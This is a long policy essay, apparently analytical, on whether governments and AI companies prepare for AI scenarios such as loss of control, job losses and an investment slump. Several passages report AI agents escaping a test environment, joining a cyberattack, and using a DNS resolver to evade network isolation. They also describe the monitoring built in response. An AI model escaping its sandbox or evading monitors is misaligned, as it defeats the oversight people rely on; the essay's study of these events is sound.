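People who expect rapid change often accuse others of ignoring it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, complains that AI companies and researchers aren't taking the problem seriously. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has told people to stop sticking their heads in the sand about the jobs AI will eliminate.

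Sceptics reply that predictions of rapid change are good for business. Fortune (2025) wrote that forecasts like Altman's and Amodei's "help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars" going into computing hardware and energy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI dates often move with funding cycles and competition between companies. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and so must manage what investors expect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on technical grounds that making language models bigger wouldn't produce human-level AI. Meta was building such models at the time, so self-interest doesn't explain his doubts very well.

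People can believe that society is underpreparing for powerful AI without accepting AI companies' forecasts of when it will arrive. A researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks society is "massively underpreparing", but gave only about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would exist by early 2027.

In May 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs and was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Anthropic's Chris Olah still saw a real possibility of very large job losses. Altman's new forecast is pleasant and suits a company that wants the public to like it, but his motives can't settle whether he is right. The forecast also follows from the evidence he cited, that fewer entry-level office jobs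 had disappeared than he expected.

### The record so far

If forecasts of rapid AI progress were mostly sales talk, they should usually be too high, and some were. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would match any worker within twenty years. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, found that most had overestimated AI progress, though it used a convenience sample, which may overrepresent the boldest predictions because people tend to remember them.

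Organised panels have more often been too low. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters thought there was a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Older forecasts based on computing power also underestimated how fast it would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

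The 2022 forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Forecasters who wanted clean energy and feared fast AI would make these errors. But the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which looks more like enthusiasm for their own fields. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

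A survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 helps to distinguish fear of AI from low expectations of it. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts were close on most technical tests. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem. So even people who feared AI and expected rapid change underestimated how much customers would pay for it. This counts against the view that their predictions were just hype, although companies could sell a great deal of AI without it ever becoming AGI.

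None of this shows whose forecasts for the 2030s to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-range questions did not tend towards any particular view of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

A decisive test would need a record of what forecasters wanted before the answers were known. If wishes drive forecasts, people who want fast progress should guess too high and people who dread it should guess too low on the same questions. The Institute's panel could run this test by asking its members what they hope for, since 264 of its experts and superforecasters have already answered the same question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart. Revisions are also informative. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later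 during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. Their revisions in both directions differ from the pattern among football fans who keep predicting too many wins for their own team.

### Comfortable for whom?

Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their own report, with people directing and checking the work, which shows how hard independence has become. They also warn against planning around comfortable futures, and which future is comfortable depends on the planner. For a government department it is probably slow progress, which leaves its existing plans intact. For an AI company it is rapid progress that goes well. A company that predicts early AGI may want that outcome and have thought very little about losing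 control of what it builds, so its forecast doesn't show that it has faced the scenario it doesn't want.

They argue for planning around inconvenient scenarios because the resulting tools often also work in milder ones. Britain's influenza planning only partly supports this, because the draft legislation helped against COVID-19 but the strategy behind it did not.

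## Which AI scenarios do governments prepare for?

Officials and researchers who plan for AI repeatedly consider six scenarios: a rival country takes the lead, someone uses AI to mount a cyber or biological attack, large numbers of people lose their jobs, operators lose control of an AI system, progress or investment slumps, and governments negotiate a slowdown. Hardly any government wants the first five, and opinions differ on the slowdown. Preparations for the first five vary a great deal, so officials' dislike of a scenario does not by itself explain poor preparation.

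### Britain's five futures

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced a set of AI scenarios it had written in 2023. Thirteen departments and agencies joined the workshops, and the outside reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | A market correction in 2028 cuts credit and investment, without a recession |
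| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Another correction in 2028, frequent cyberattacks, and some AI systems that evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies agree on safety standards but struggle to check who complies |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
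| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The leading AI system hides its own goals and controls critical systems |

The five scenarios show that officials did not avoid unpleasant possibilities. In two of them, operators lose control of AI systems, and the Take-Off text mentions a possible "existential threat". The one mostly positive scenario, Augmented Growth, is new. Officials added it to balance the risks with opportunities.

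The Office "encourages" policy teams to use the scenarios, but doesn't ask them to name who would act in each future, estimate what the response would cost, meet a deadline or report back. It deliberately left British policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them.

One exercise the Office recommends is backcasting, in which a team picks the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would bring it about. A department that did only this would be planning around its preferences. The Office also recommends stress testing, which would correct this by trying a policy against all five futures, but departments are free to skip it.

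The only worked example comes from the health department, which assumed advanced AI and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This left out both scenarios with a market crash, which matters because a hospital that relies on an AI supplier needs to know what to do if the supplier goes bankrupt. But the department kept the most frightening scenario, so dislike can hardly explain the omission.

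None of the five futures includes a negotiated slowdown. Augmented Growth comes closest, with its safety standards. British officials list universal support for safety standards among the possible shocks they don't expect to happen. They would presumably welcome it, so a scenario can be left out of the main plans because people think it unlikely, even when they like it.

### A chronic risk

British emergency planners work mainly from the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified assessment that ranked influenza as the top risk before COVID-19. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, lists 87 risks, and AI is not one of them.

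*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that officials divide risks into two types. Acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks weaken a country over many years. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

Whether a risk is labelled acute or chronic affects how the government plans for it. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), each acute risk has a lead department, scores for likelihood and impact, and a worst-case scenario for planners. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without scoring them, because officials thought probabilities were poorly suited to slow-moving problems. Its remedies are examples and may not be government policy.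 Ministers promised a new edition before the end of the Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

The register does cover AI indirectly. Departments responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks would make it worse, and the guide mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This approach works when AI adds to a familiar danger, but it works badly for loss of control, which may involve no attacker and resemble no familiar accident.

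The Cabinet Office said in an earlier edition that it left out chronic risks to keep the register usable for emergency responders. That is a good reason to leave out slow changes such as the decline of an occupation, but operators could lose control of an AI system in an afternoon. Officials already treat climate change as chronic and the heatwaves it worsens as acute, and they could divide AI risks the same way.

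They wouldn't need a precise probability to do it. The register's lowest band covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance over five years, or roughly one in 2,500 a year. Officials have also included "Disease X", a pandemic caused by a germ that nobody has identified, and put its chance at 5–25%. Past pandemics give them a base rate for that estimate, but no country has yet had a national emergency because an AI system escaped its operators' control.

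Several of the seven risks that officials added in 2026 follow recent problems. They include cyberattacks on water systems and a category for digital failures that draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, according to Defence Online (2026). If this pattern holds, loss of control will enter the register after a serious incident. On 21 July, a week after publication, OpenAI disclosed a small incident in which its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into other systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it a warning shot.

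Ministers have at least considered the scenario. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a written question whether the next register would include it. He replied that the science department's own AI risk register already did. The science minister Kanishka Narayan, asked in a second question what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government, named none. He described research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI behave as intended. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces both replies.

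Mengesha and colleagues found that gap too. They consider the government's 2026 assessment of 23 emergency capabilities the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, but no body is responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would need. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to the lawyer Tom Whittaker. Evidence to UK Parliament on a bill about incident reporting warned that the AI Security Institute would receive none of the incident data. The Institute for Government has also published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, an article on how Andy Burnham's government could handle the risks of AI.

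### Two hours in the Situation Room

American officials have rehearsed AI crises at RAND in two-hour exercises called "Day After" games. The players act as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They face a serious crisis that is also a sign that AI may be about to transform the world. The players first work out what the crisis means for the country, then discuss what to do and recommend a response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

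Rich Girven, who writes about the games for RAND, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion push to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already reached it and asks Washington for help. Over six sessions, players lacked a credible way to check the technical claims and an established way of working with frontier AI companies. They also needed faster threat analysis and the ability to act very quickly.

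The Viral Uplift scenario starts with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. It causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The players' recommendations depended on questions they couldn't settle, such as whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only amplifies them, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people misusing them. Their top request was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much in a natural pandemic.

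The scenario closest to loss of control is Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of it and ten of a virus scenario. RAND set the schedule, so the difference is weak evidence of which scenario officials preferred to rehearse.

RAND's two-hour discussion games are a much less demanding test than Exercise Cygnus, Britain's three-day influenza rehearsal. Even after Cygnus, officials didn't finish most of the follow-up work, and RAND can't require an agency to buy whatever the players lacked. The games are stronger evidence that officials are willing to consider these scenarios than that they are prepared for them.

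*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. Such an incident would embarrass the players' own government, so the exercises are evidence against the idea that officials refuse to think about failures they would be blamed for. In Canada, the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios immediately.

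### Washington and Brussels

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, and what rivals might do with it. It must also propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and limit their risks, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its remit covers only the armed forces, so it excludes scenarios such as mass unemployment or a financial crash.

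Outside the Pentagon, planning is thinner. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called the status quo insufficient because a handful of companies hold most of the expertise and share information with the government voluntarily. It recommended contingency plans for AI crises, regular exercises with companies, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government. Because the Trump administration wants American dominance in AI and dislikes heavy regulation, CNAS argued that preparing for a disaster would protect the industry, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades.

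States have started to require some reporting. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, frontier AI companies must report serious safety incidents to the state. Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws like this rest on the assumption that whoever receives the report can trace the incident's cause and contain the damage.

The European Commission has stronger powers than the British government. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model that poses a serious risk. The Act's voluntary code lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies should assess.

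Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, still judge Europe underprepared. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They want the European Commission's president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", similar to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A lead author with technical credibility and high political standing would deliver it within about six months and present it to the heads of government.

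Negele and colleagues' evidence is mostly about competition. They note that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months. Fixing either would help if a rival took the lead but would do nothing about loss of control. They also quote Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, who said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Europe's leaders apparently did not delay planning because they thought AGI was far away.

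### Money

The figures below come from announcements and requests between 2024 and 2026. They give only a rough idea because governments announce AI budgets in different ways.

| | Safety testing and research | Adoption and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million for the safety institute that became CAISI (2024) | $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems (2026 budget) |
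| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute (2025) | £2 billion over several years for the AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) |
| European Union | About €9 million in contracts to help the Commission assess AI risks (2025) | A planned €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres (2025) |

The gap is widest in the United States and the EU and much narrower in Britain. But a wide gap doesn't prove that a government underprepares. Computers and weapons cost far more than tests, and the EU figure leaves out the salaries of the officials who enforce the AI Act. The cost-benefit benchmark depends on what the next pound would achieve, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI safety research.

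Governments can find large sums to prepare for an event they dread when it resembles one they have just lived through. The British government is spending £1.83 billion on a network of biosecurity centres and about £1 billion on health protection for its new pandemic strategy. The money for the centres alone would run the AI Security Institute for about 28 years. None of the pandemic spending is specifically for AI, but better laboratories would help against a virus designed with AI.

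### Who plans for a slump?

The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. A slump in AI would undermine growth that ministers are counting on, so the government's preparation for one is a good test of whether hope distorts planning.

The Bank of England has warned since October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies look stretched. That December it also discussed the sector's borrowing, citing industry estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years, with about half of it financed externally, mostly through debt. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank also drew attention to AI valuations in late 2025.

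The Bank of England can prepare for an AI-related crash without predicting how AI will develop. In its 2025 stress test, the largest British banks had to show that they could survive a 5% fall in national output, 8.5% unemployment and a 28% fall in house prices. Banks that pass have enough capital to withstand a crash of that size, whatever causes it. The test is less informative about the private lenders and bond investors who finance much of the construction of AI infrastructure, and it doesn't help a government department whose AI supplier has failed.

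The slump in Slow Burn is much milder, with no recession. This need not be because government scientists want AI to succeed, since the difference between their job and that of central bankers is enough to explain it. Central bankers have a legal duty to keep the financial system stable and routinely rehearse severe crashes, while the scientists were trying to write five contrasting stories.

### Six scenarios, three governments

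The table shows what each government has for each scenario. "Published scenario" and "Exercise" include RAND's work, because senior officials took part in it. A dash means there is no prominent public example specific to AI or, for a slump, to financial crashes. Governments may have secret plans, and all three have ordinary unemployment benefits.

| Scenario | Government | Published scenario | Responsible body | Legal powers | Money | Exercise |
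|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes the lead | US | Two Moonshots (2025) | Pentagon steering committee (2026) | Chip export controls (2022) | $13.4bn request for autonomous systems (2026) | Six sessions (2025) |
| | UK | Slow Burn, Take-Off (2026) | Sovereign AI Unit (2025) | Takeover screening (2022) | Up to £500m for the unit (2025) | – |
| | EU | – | European Commission | Investment screening (2020) | €20bn data-centre fund, planned (2025) | – |
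| AI-assisted attack | US | Viral Uplift (2026) | Several agencies | General emergency powers | – | Ten sessions (2026) |
| | UK | Open Frontier (2026) | National Cyber Security Centre and others | Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | £1.83bn for biosecurity centres (2026) | Home defence exercise, due 2027 |
| | EU | FlowGPT (2026) | AI Office | AI Act (2026) | Part of €9m (2025) | Three national sessions (2026) |
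| Large job losses | US | – | Research hub, planned (2025) | – | – | – |
| | UK | Transformation Economy (2026) | AI and the Future of Work Unit (2026) | – | – | – |
| | EU | – | – | – | Fund for workers after mass layoffs (2021 rules) | – |
| Loss of control | US | Robot Insurgency (2025) | CAISI, for testing only | Californian reporting law (2026) | Part of $10m (2024) | Four sessions (2025) |
| | UK | Open Frontier, Take-Off (2026) | AI Security Institute, for research only | – | Up to £27m (2026) | – |
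| | EU | – | AI Office | AI Act (2026) | Part of €9m (2025) | – |
| Slump | US | – | Federal Reserve | Bank capital rules | Banks' own capital | General stress test (yearly) |
| | UK | Slow Burn, Open Frontier (2026) | Bank of England | Bank capital rules | Banks' own capital | General stress test (2025) |
| | EU | – | European Central Bank | Bank capital rules | Banks' own capital | General stress test (2025) |
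| Negotiated slowdown | US | The Corked Bottle (2025) | – | – | – | – |
| | UK | – | – | – | – | – |
| | EU | – | – | – | – | – |

The Corked Bottle is a future that RAND sketched, in which countries halt AGI development after a large AI malfunction.

China publishes too little of its planning to fill a row in the table. Its national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials should watch. A framework that Chinese regulators updated that September discusses loss of control.

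### Do the gaps follow dislike?

The rows on AI-assisted attacks are the fullest, followed closely by those on a slump and on a rival's lead. None of the three governments wants any of these scenarios, so dislike has not stopped them from preparing. UK ministers could have avoided an uncomfortable subject, but in April 2026 the government wrote to business leaders to tell them to plan for rapid gains in AI capabilities within a year, because of the cyber threat.

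Attacks also have precedents and existing institutions to deal with them. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing agencies could partly handle AI-assisted cyber and biological crises but were much less able to handle loss of control. Nearly all the capabilities they rated would need advance preparation. The same team wrote the scenarios and rated the capabilities, so the ratings are informed opinion, not measurement. Still, they are consistent with the table, in which governments have done most to prepare for dangers their agencies already understood.

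Disputes over probability don't fully explain which AI scenarios governments prepare for. Experts disagree as much about when a rival might reach AGI as about loss of control, yet governments have spent billions preparing for a rival's AGI. The obvious purchases for officials who fear falling behind are chips and data centres, which are also useful if no race happens.

The only entry in the slowdown rows is RAND's sketch. None of the three governments has a prominent public plan of its own for a slowdown, though their attitudes toward one differ. The Trump administration is openly hostile to restraints on AI, while the EU has passed the strictest AI law of the three and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023. If dislike of a slowdown were the main reason for not planning, the EU and Britain would probably have planned noticeably more than the United States. They may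 think a slowdown is unlikely, or that only the United States and China could agree to one. It would still be useful to plan how to verify compliance with an agreement, since a government would need to know this whether or not it wanted the agreement.

Large job losses are the best candidate for a scenario that governments neglect because they dislike it. Mass unemployment is familiar, governments know several remedies, and there is no enemy to blame. All three governments are promoting the technology that would cause the losses, so by planning for job losses they would admit that their own policy might hurt voters. David Cameron faced the same difficulty with a plan for leaving the EU. On the other hand, Transformation Economy bluntly and publicly describes recession-level unemployment, and the forecasters in the previous section expected fairly normal economic growth up to 2030. A government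 that believed them could reasonably rely on ordinary benefits for now.

Uncertain odds and unclear remedies are a weaker excuse for not preparing for loss of control. They are good reasons not to spend a billion pounds on it, but poor reasons not to decide which department would take charge, which companies it would call and what it could legally order them to do. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and they expect this to cost little. Inexpensive tasks often go undone when nobody is responsible for them, as happened with the briefing paper on South Korea after Exercise Alice, and so far nobody has been responsible for choosing these institutions.

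## Which AI scenarios do AI companies prepare for?

Three scenarios would hurt a frontier AI company badly. Its own model could cause a disaster. A law, or an agreement among rivals, could make it stop training new models. Or progress or demand could stall while the company still owed money for computers.

Shareholders would bear most of the cost of a pause or a stall, but a disaster would mostly hurt people who own no shares. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore spend too little on preventing a disaster, even if it judged the odds correctly. This explanation matters less for governments, because people harmed by a disaster such as a flood can vote against those in office.

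### Planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) first reported, on 9 October, that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Curi wrote that unnamed top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", but said the company did not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

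The executives were planning for a public and political revolt after the event. They assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but would struggle because few members of Congress understand the technology, the economy depends on building data centres, and anyone can already download powerful models. The planning included some testing of worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a disaster.

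These executives do not seem to be in denial, since many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. But the planning she describes would mostly reduce the damage to the companies. Briefing Congress might also help it handle a crisis better, but would do little for a city that had lost its water supply.

### Stopping or containing a disaster

The companies also work on preventing and containing harm, and have described this work in more detail. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that the test-environment escape OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved thousands of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

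OpenAI then introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimated that its new controls would increase the computing needed for some aspects of training by an average of 20% (Fortune, 2026).

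Much of this followed the July attack, but Anthropic had started moving product engineers to security work in April, and eventually moved about 150. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features, and that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could finish.

OpenAI's improvements failed within about a month. On 20 September, an agent taking an information-search test, which was supposed to have no internet access, found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had prepared for escapes but missed this route, and it acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions.

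### The grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers used 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how companies plan to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
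|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Existential safety was the weakest area for all three leading companies. The Future of Life Institute writes that no company scored above C- in this area, though the highest such grade on its own scorecard is D+. The companies also earned Ds and Fs for existential safety in the previous edition, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025).

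The grades are a limited measure of preparation. The evidence stops on 3 June, before the July attack and everything the companies did afterwards. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, so some of their low marks may come from not responding, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) makes clear. The reviewers also graded against an absolute standard, so if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, every company should fail, however hard it tries. Their complaint about current methods for inspecting models, that "detection is not prevention", is partly about the state of the science.

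But some of their recommendations need no new science. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers want the company to end that power. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a model's release without the executives' agreement. Like the governments in the previous section, companies have not made some decisions about authority that would take few resources.

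### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to ensuring that AI much smarter than people would behave as intended. It gave itself four years to solve the problem. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would do the work.

Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

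That summer Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new version is easier to meet, because safety efforts can include testing a new product before launch, which the company would do anyway. Without a published breakdown of OpenAI's computing use, outsiders can't check either version.

Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the promise would have provided less computing power than it seemed to. It covered a fifth of what the company had in mid-2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in that time, the whole allocation would equal 2% of the later total. The 20% of extra computing that OpenAI's 2026 controls require is for monitoring and securing models during training, not for research on how to align their successors.

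Cost and short time horizons are more likely explanations for this episode than wishful thinking. OpenAI's leaders publicly acknowledged the danger and set up a team to deal with it, but the team had to compete for chips with products that would earn money the same year.

### Pauses, chosen and forced

AI companies are nervous about a pause imposed by others. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, 2026) reported in March that several chief executives had privately said public hostility could feed a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Outsiders can't tell whether his preference against a pause influenced his forecast that one is infeasible.

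OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless halted some of their own work several times in 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer | To bring monitoring, alignment and security up to standard |
| Anthropic, disclosed in September | Training in some environments | To install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments |
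| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | To close the gap that the 20 September escape had exposed |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, without any particular incident |

In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it by rewarding success at tasks.

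OpenAI's pauses were partial. In August it continued work on customer products and smaller training runs (Fortune, 2026). Staff reviewed research jobs one at a time before letting them resume (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Altman said then that OpenAI would act alone until the whole field agreed on safety standards (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). After the September pause, the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

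Anthropic's delay is the better evidence of planning ahead, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

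#### How much does six weeks buy?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026) is less impressed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He writes for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, whose model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

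Two to three days is about 5 to 7% of the company's 42-day wait. The effect is so small because staff can still run experiments and improve their methods while the big training run is on hold. They should therefore have better methods when it starts.

Another commitment sounds smaller but could achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays would accumulate because each new generation of models would bring another wait.

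Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since a company can give up a good part of its lead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group favours a much longer pause. But a delay meant to improve security should also be judged by how much security improved, which the number of days doesn't measure.

#### Would this help in a forced pause?

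A company that had to stop training for a year would need enough money to keep operating, useful work for its researchers, and a way to prove that it had stopped. The voluntary pauses gave both companies practice at reassigning staff and deciding when to restart. They were better rehearsals than a tabletop exercise because real projects stopped. But they lasted only weeks, the companies chose the terms, and customers could still buy the existing models.

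Neither company has a prominent public plan for a long compulsory halt. The planning that Curi describes is meant to influence Congress, which might make such a halt less likely or less severe. By the cost-benefit benchmark, a company that lobbied hard and planned little could therefore be acting sensibly in its own interest. The public might not benefit, however, since the halt might be a good idea.

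### A stall

Companies have bet heavily on AI continuing to improve and sell. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The construction boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in.

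How much of this they could cancel depends on the contracts, most of which are private. The safest guesses are about kinds of spending:

| Commitment | How easily a company could get out |
|---|---|
| Plans for future years with no signed contract | It can simply cut them |
| Orders for chips and equipment | It may be able to cancel for a fee, delay delivery or resell |
| Long contracts for electricity | Many require payment whether or not the buyer uses the power |
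| Data-centre leases | Tenants can rarely walk away for free, though some can sublet |
| Buildings already under construction | It can stop work, but it loses most of what it has spent |

Meta and Microsoft have both considered that they might need less data-centre capacity than they had planned for. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture to build a giant data centre in Louisiana, and agreed to lease it for four years at first, with options to extend. In return for that flexibility, it guaranteed part of the building's value, so it might owe investors a large payment if it left early. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported in February 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases.

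Only two of the five, Alphabet and Meta, are known mainly for developing their own frontier models, though they also have other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the others. If demand for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models collapsed, these suppliers could still owe rent on empty buildings, which is one reason the Bank of England worries about the sector's borrowing.

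#### Is buying too much a sign of wishful thinking?

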